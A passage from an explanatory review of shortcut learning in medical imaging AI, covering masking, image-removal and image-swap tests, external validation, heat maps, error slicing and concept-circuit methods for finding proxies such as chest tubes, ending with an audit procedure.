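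More strangely, the networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs for all five conditions in the study.

Hiding the lungs doesn't always hide the disease. Fluid beside the lungs may extend past the mask, and an enlarged heart is still visible when only the lungs are blacked out. Sourget and colleagues therefore gave masked images to a radiology resident, who found 2 of the 35 conditions present in images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. This supports the view that the networks used cues that doctors don't, although it is one reader's judgement on a small set.

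The test can also miss a proxy that lies in the same place as the target. The researchers repeated it on 1,345 photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. With the disc hidden, the AUROC was 0.58 or lower, and with only the disc visible it was 0.78, as one would hope. But when they slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two classes, the AUROC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the size of the disc, which on its own is not a sign of glaucoma.

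### Answering without the image

For VLMs, developers can withhold the whole image and keep the question. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with four large models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. *Mirage* also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, this model beat every large multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

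The share of accuracy that a model keeps when images are removed overstates how well it can answer without them, because guessing already earns some accuracy. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), removing the images from a test with four options per question lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 53.9% to 36.5%, so the model kept 68% of its accuracy. But it kept only 40% of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, so most of that above-chance accuracy depended on the images.

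When Asadi and colleagues told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they didn't mention that it was missing, so a test that announces the missing image can underestimate how much a model gets from the text. A text-only model trained on the benchmark's own questions gives a stricter baseline. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a model without images scored 53.75%. With images, MedGemma 27B scored 48.0% and Qwen3.5 27B scored 68.0%, so only the Qwen3.5 27B result is hard to explain by cues in the text.

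An image can affect which questions a model gets right even if removing it barely lowers accuracy. Let p₁₀ be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the image, and p₀₁ the share it gets right only without it. The drop in accuracy is p₁₀ − p₀₁, which can be near zero even when both shares are large. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, reports that removing the image changed whether the answer was correct on 16.3% of questions, although the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Results should therefore include both p₁₀ and p₀₁.

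### Swapping the image

Removing an image also puts a model in a situation it may handle oddly. One model in the study by Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, declined to answer any question about the presence of a finding once its X-ray was gone, which says little about how it answers when the X-ray is there. They therefore also swapped the X-ray for another patient's and kept the question. In one swap the new patient had the same correct answer as the first, and in the other the opposite one. A system that follows the label should change its answer much more often in the second case. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed, in per cent:

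| System | Same correct answer | Opposite correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (RAD-DINO) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The difference for Gemma uses only the cases with both swaps.) LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. On the questions about findings, its accuracy was therefore 59.7%, but its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases, was exactly 50%.

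Swapping an image for one with the opposite label can show that a system uses the image, but a system that only detects chest tubes could also pass this test. If most patients with a collapsed lung have a tube and most others don't, the swap usually changes the tube status along with the label. To distinguish detecting a collapsed lung from detecting a tube, the replacement should have the opposite label but the same tube status. Either the original or the replacement is then a conflict case, where the presence or absence of a tube suggests the wrong label.

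Lotfinia and colleagues tested reliance on the target more directly by blacking out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Gemma changed 29.8% of its correct answers, compared with 9.6% when a mask of the same size covered a matched area elsewhere. The image classifier, which had followed the label best in the swap test, changed only 6.3%, compared with 2.8% with the control mask. A classifier that relied on proxies would behave this way. But all of these images were positive, and the same classifier answered "yes" to 77% of random noise images, so some of its unchanged answers may be a default "yes".

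### Data from another site

Testing at a second hospital, which is standard advice, exposes proxies that exist only at the first hospital but not those that both share. In the pneumothorax data described earlier, a perfect tube detector would find 80% of the collapsed lungs in one collection and 75% of the one-sided cases at another hospital. A developer could easily mistake those results for good generalisation.

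In *What Do Neural Networks Learn in Image Classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues reported that networks may classify pictures by a less visible cue, a few spatial frequencies (roughly, how fine or coarse the patterns are). They reported that such frequency shortcuts can also transfer to other datasets.

Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on full images from a second X-ray collection. For fluid around the lungs, the network trained without lungs reached an AUROC of 0.63, while the one trained on lungs alone reached 0.53. This may be partly because the fluid lies outside the lung outline and because neither network had seen unmasked images before. For pneumothorax, the network trained on lungs alone did better, with 0.60 against 0.51, so the external test did not consistently favour training on the intended region.

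A drop in accuracy at the second site is also ambiguous, because it can occur without the loss of a visual proxy. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, a text-only model scored 57.5% on questions about findings in the first dataset and 47.1% in CheXpert, though it received no images from either. It answered "yes" to most questions, and "yes" was the right answer less often in CheXpert. Its balanced accuracy was at chance on both datasets.

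Before relying on images from a second hospital, a developer should count how often target and proxy disagree in them. If they disagree as rarely as in the training data, the new images add little, however many there are or however far away the hospital is. A few hundred images from the original hospital in which target and proxy disagree would be a better test.

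## Finding out which cue a trained system uses

Testing on conflict cases only works if somebody has thought of the proxy. Blacking out the lungs can show that a network responds to something outside them, but it doesn't identify what that is. An auditor therefore has to test suspected proxies and, as a separate task, discover ones that nobody has thought of.

In both tasks, a correlation in the data is worth checking, but the model may not use it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, therefore first searches the data for correlations and then uses causal analysis to find which ones the model relies on.

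### Adding a suspected proxy to an image

The most direct test changes only the proxy and checks whether the system's answer changes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure this with a spurious score. They start with images that lack the proxy and that the classifier does not assign to the class the proxy accompanied in training. They then add the proxy and calculate the share of images that the classifier now assigns to that class. In their experiments, a score above 0.85 meant that a model relied on the proxy, and a score below 0.1 meant that it did not.

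For a pneumothorax detector, the test would add a tube to X-rays of healthy lungs. A score near 1 would show that a tube is enough for a positive answer, but the detector might also respond to a visible lung edge alone. To find out, the auditor also has to erase the tube from X-rays of collapsed lungs and see whether the answer stays positive.

Some suspected proxies are diseases, which are harder to add to a picture than a tag or a tube. Sick patients often have several conditions at once, so a model might raise its score for pneumonia because the heart is enlarged. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces an image editor to test for this. The editor adds noise to a compressed version of a real X-ray, then removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". A strength setting controls how far the result can depart from the original. The editor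 combines two existing programs, one that generates chest X-rays from text and one that modifies ordinary pictures, so it needed no further training.

The researchers took X-rays without any recorded finding, made six versions of each X-ray by adding one finding per version, and ran four publicly available models on all of them. They converted each score to a percentile rank among the model's scores for the whole collection and measured the median change.

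In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for others. With ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points. A large change in rank can correspond to a small change in probability if most of a model's scores lie close together, so these figures measure sensitivity better than they measure how many diagnoses would change.

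### What else the edit changed

Two readers who didn't know the prompts examined 800 edited X-rays. They judged 93% realistic and found the requested condition in 89–99% of cases for six of the eight conditions. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70% of cases, so Cooke and colleagues dropped them. Brightness changed only in the expected part of the body for each condition. The edited X-rays resembled the originals more than other people's X-rays did. Whether they resembled the originals more than a real later X-ray of the same patient did depended on which network measured the resemblance.

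Some edits added more than the requested condition. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema and in 35–50% of those with any other added condition, so a model that raises its score for an enlarged heart after an edit adds a lung mass may be right. The researchers removed images with unrequested findings outside their list of eight, but an enlarged heart is on that list. They did compare the models' scores with how often the readers saw each pair of findings together. The change in hernia scores after adding oedema is better evidence of a shortcut, because hernia isn't among the findings that the editor often added without being requested.

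Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the editor may leave traces too subtle for readers to see. This is a serious possibility because image encoders can detect compression and camera type. A good control would pass each X-ray through the editor without adding a finding, much as Luo and colleagues re-rendered robot scenes with every object left in place. Any score change that also occurs in the control comes from the editing.

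The researchers then trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from one American collection, which they call NIH, and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUROC with that of an existing model trained only on real images from the same collection:

| Finding | NIH, held-out images | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Oedema | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
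| Fluid around the lungs | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
| Hernia | 0.82 → 0.92 | – | 0.78 → 0.90 |
| Lung mass | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.84 → 0.83 |

The new model's output also changed much less when findings were added. But the higher AUROC may not come entirely from removing shortcuts. The X-ray generator inside the editor was trained on another hospital's images, so the synthetic X-rays brought in extra information. Different teams also trained the two models separately.

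Retraining also made the model tend to score a finding too low when another was present, because each edit was meant to add exactly one finding. Cooke and colleagues call this "reverse" shortcut learning and suggest adding several findings to one image to prevent it.

### Heat maps and the right region

When an auditor doesn't already have a cue in mind to test, the most common search tool is a heat map of the pixels that influence the output. The simplest method computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which is how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The auditor then looks through many maps for bright areas away from the target. If the maps for "pneumothorax" are bright along tubes, the system may be relying on the tubes. Adebayo and colleagues cite a well-known example in which such an explanation showed that a classifier relied on snow to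 recognise wolves.

Heat maps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical models too, but experts have to review many maps to find them. Cooke and colleagues also cite studies in which some heat maps barely changed after researchers replaced the network's parameters with random values. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture and revealed little about what the network had learned.

A heat map can highlight the right region without showing which property of that region the network uses. In Sourget and colleagues' glaucoma test, a network that saw only the optic disc responded to the disc's size, but a heat map would have highlighted the disc whatever property of it the network used. Internal signals such as attention can mislead in a similar way. In one robot policy, attention followed an object that had been moved, but the arm often went to the object's old position.

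### Can people find a proxy they don't suspect?

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on models whose proxy they had planted themselves. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then compared models that relied on the proxy with clean ones, using three kinds of explanation:

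- Heat maps, made by four different methods.
- Concept tests (TCAV), which measure how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines.
- Rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer.

When a tag was present in the hand X-rays and the model relied on it, the heat maps agreed fairly well with an ideal map that marked only the tag, with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 (1 is identical). But the maps of clean models also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a tag it ignores. Concept tests gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them. None of the heat-map methods detected the blur reliably, and concept tests did poorly on it even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

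The researchers also compared maps of images without the proxy, to imitate an auditor who does not suspect a particular cue. For the tag and the hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave maps with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between the two models, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. But a real auditor has no clean copy of the model for comparison, and the difference does not reveal that the model uses a tag when the tag is absent from the image.

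The most direct evidence comes from a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were told about possible proxies and others weren't. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Model with proxy, not told | Model with proxy, told |
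|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people slightly less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but no group clearly rejected it. Only the group with concept tests clearly rejected the model when warned.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare explanation methods when the proxy is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. Even if an explanation contains enough information to reveal a proxy, a person looking at it may not notice the proxy.

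### Grouping the errors

Error-subset discovery, also called slice discovery, starts from the system's mistakes:

1. Run the system on labelled images that it did not train on.
2. Describe each image by a network's internal features or by recorded facts such as the scanner.
3. Group similar images, and find the groups with unusually many errors.
4. Have a person look at each of those groups and work out what its images share.

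For example, when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered chest X-rays, drains were much rarer in the high-error cluster than in the low-error one, so someone who had never thought of drains could have noticed the difference.

That pattern doesn't prove the classifier used the drain. Patients without a drain might have smaller collapses, which are harder to see. Comparing collapses of the same size, or editing the drain out of an image, would help distinguish the two explanations.

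Chance can also produce groups with high error rates. If a system with a 10% error rate makes its mistakes at random, and an auditor divides 1,000 images into 50 groups of 20, about two groups will have an error rate of 25% or more. The auditor should therefore check any suspicious group on new images. A more basic limit is that the method depends on errors. If the test set has no conflict cases, a system that follows the proxy makes few mistakes on it, and grouping those mistakes won't reveal the proxy.

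### Concept circuits

Another approach examines the model's parameters. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply it to vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and process them in a series of layers. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the computation in each layer with a set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to things that people recognise, such as wheels or windows. The search for shortcuts then works as follows:

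1. For a class such as "freight car", find the feature with the most influence on the class score.
2. Compute a weight for the connection from each earlier feature to that one, using the transcoder's parameters.
3. Using pictures of the class from three collections, count how often each earlier feature is active together with the class feature.
4. Flag the features with a high weight that are rarely active in those pictures.
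5. Look at the images that activate a flagged feature most strongly, and give the feature a name.

In step 4, a high weight suggests that the model relies on the feature, and low co-activation suggests that the feature doesn't usually accompany the class elsewhere. The method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

Both findings match earlier work. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) had already collected images that showed the feature without the object, and found that models classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, even when the picture showed bees on a feeder and "bee" was an available answer. These images test whether models behave as the circuit suggests. But rediscovering two known shortcuts doesn't show how often the method finds unknown ones, or how many of its other flags would be false.

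Chen and colleagues checked that their weights matter to the model's predictions. They replaced the ten most important concepts for a class with their average values, which lowered mean accuracy over 50 classes from 60% to 22% in one model, from 70% to 44% in a second and from 76% to 62% in a third. Removing random concepts had little effect. This test is important because an auditor can find a feature inside a network that doesn't affect its answer. However, the test covered the strongest concepts, which are a different set from the flagged ones. The researchers also warn that raw weights can be large between unrelated features that rarely occur together, which closely resembles the pattern the method looks for.

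The rule would probably miss the chest tube. Tubes accompany most collapsed lungs at more than one hospital, so a tube feature would have both a high weight and high co-activation, and Chen and colleagues call such concepts "causal". The rule can find cues that are rare outside the training data, but it can't distinguish the target from a proxy that accompanies it everywhere. The flagging is automatic, but people still have to interpret the features.

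*Position* (2025) argues that a related tool, the sparse autoencoder, is useful for finding concepts that a researcher couldn't have specified beforehand, despite a series of negative results about its usefulness. Its features would then suggest cues that the system might be using, but researchers still need to test separately whether it uses them.

### Several shortcuts within one dataset

Averaging heat maps over a dataset can hide a cue that occurs in only some images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes an audit of a whole dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) extends it to individual images.

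Their audit compares three networks: the one under examination, a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a network trained to recognise a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. For each image, they divide the three heat maps into a grid and rank the cells by influence. Let u, w and v be the rankings from the audited, reference and attribute networks. Linear regression removes from u and v whatever w explains, which leaves the residuals r_u and r_v. The shortcut score is

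ρ = corr(r_u, r_v).

A high score means the audited network resembles the attribute network in ways the reference network doesn't explain. The correlation is a sum over grid cells, so the researchers can map how much each cell contributes. They make a similar map for the task by comparing the audited and reference networks after removing what the attribute network explains. They then group the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns and inspect the images that best fit each one.

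They tested the audit on five datasets in which they had deliberately made the attribute predict the label. On chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the attribute was sex. The task maps concentrated on the lungs, while the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow or on low regions outside the lungs. On portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair. The task maps tended to highlight the hair, while the shortcut maps tended to highlight clothing and background.

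The groups also helped to locate errors. When the researchers ranked new images by the error rate of the group each image belonged to, the top fifth contained between 32% and 74% of all errors, depending on the dataset and network. But ranking images by how poorly the audited network agreed with the reference network was simpler and found more errors in nine of ten comparisons. The main benefit of the groups is therefore that people can inspect them.

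On the chest X-rays, masking each group's shortcut regions narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups by 6 to 7 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy. Masking widened the gap on tissue images, where staining and scanner differences spread over the whole picture. Achara and colleagues caution that their maps don't establish which regions cause a decision. On X-rays, some of the fluid can lie outside the lung outline, so a "shortcut" region may contain real evidence.

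The audit requires labels for the suspected attribute and a roughly balanced training set, so it can't find a proxy that nobody has named. It is more useful when someone suspects an attribute but doesn't know how it shows up in the images. Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery first to find candidate attributes.

### Has newer work overturned the 2022 result?

Newer methods, including concept circuits, make it easier to find candidate cues. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents another, which extracts the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, has audio-language models describe them, and uses a language model to list the concepts that recur. A person then reads a list of words instead of hundreds of heat maps. A similar procedure could work for images.

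But nobody seems to have repeated the blinded study with these tools, so the 2022 finding is still the best evidence about what people notice without a warning. That study used older explanation methods and planted proxies, so it doesn't prove that the newer tools would fail.

### An order of work for an auditor

1. List the suspected proxies, and score the system on real conflict cases for each. Real images have no editing artefacts, and the result shows directly how much harm a proxy could do.
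2. Edit each suspected proxy into some images and out of others, and pass control images through the same editor. For a robot policy, move the object or change the instruction.
3. Group the errors on one half of the test images and check the worst groups on the other half. Use heat maps or concept features to describe what the images in a group share.
4. Treat each description as a new suspect and return to the first two steps.
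5. After retraining, repeat the tests on new images, including some that contain both the target and the proxy, in case the system has learned a reverse shortcut.

If the system's answers follow the edited proxy while the target stays the same, and the control images show no such effect, the training data needs more conflict cases or a better balance between the groups. If the system does badly on conflict cases but editing the proxy makes no difference, those cases may just be harder, and more real examples of them would be a better remedy.

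A system that fails on the cases it exists to find should not be used, whatever its average accuracy. For software that decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first, those cases are collapsed lungs without a chest tube, and the hospital should set the highest acceptable miss rate before testing. The system also should not be used if there are too few such cases to estimate its miss rate, or if it is still highly accurate when the target is hidden and nobody can explain why. A reassuring heat map doesn't override any of these reasons, and a strange heat map alone isn't enough to rule the system out.
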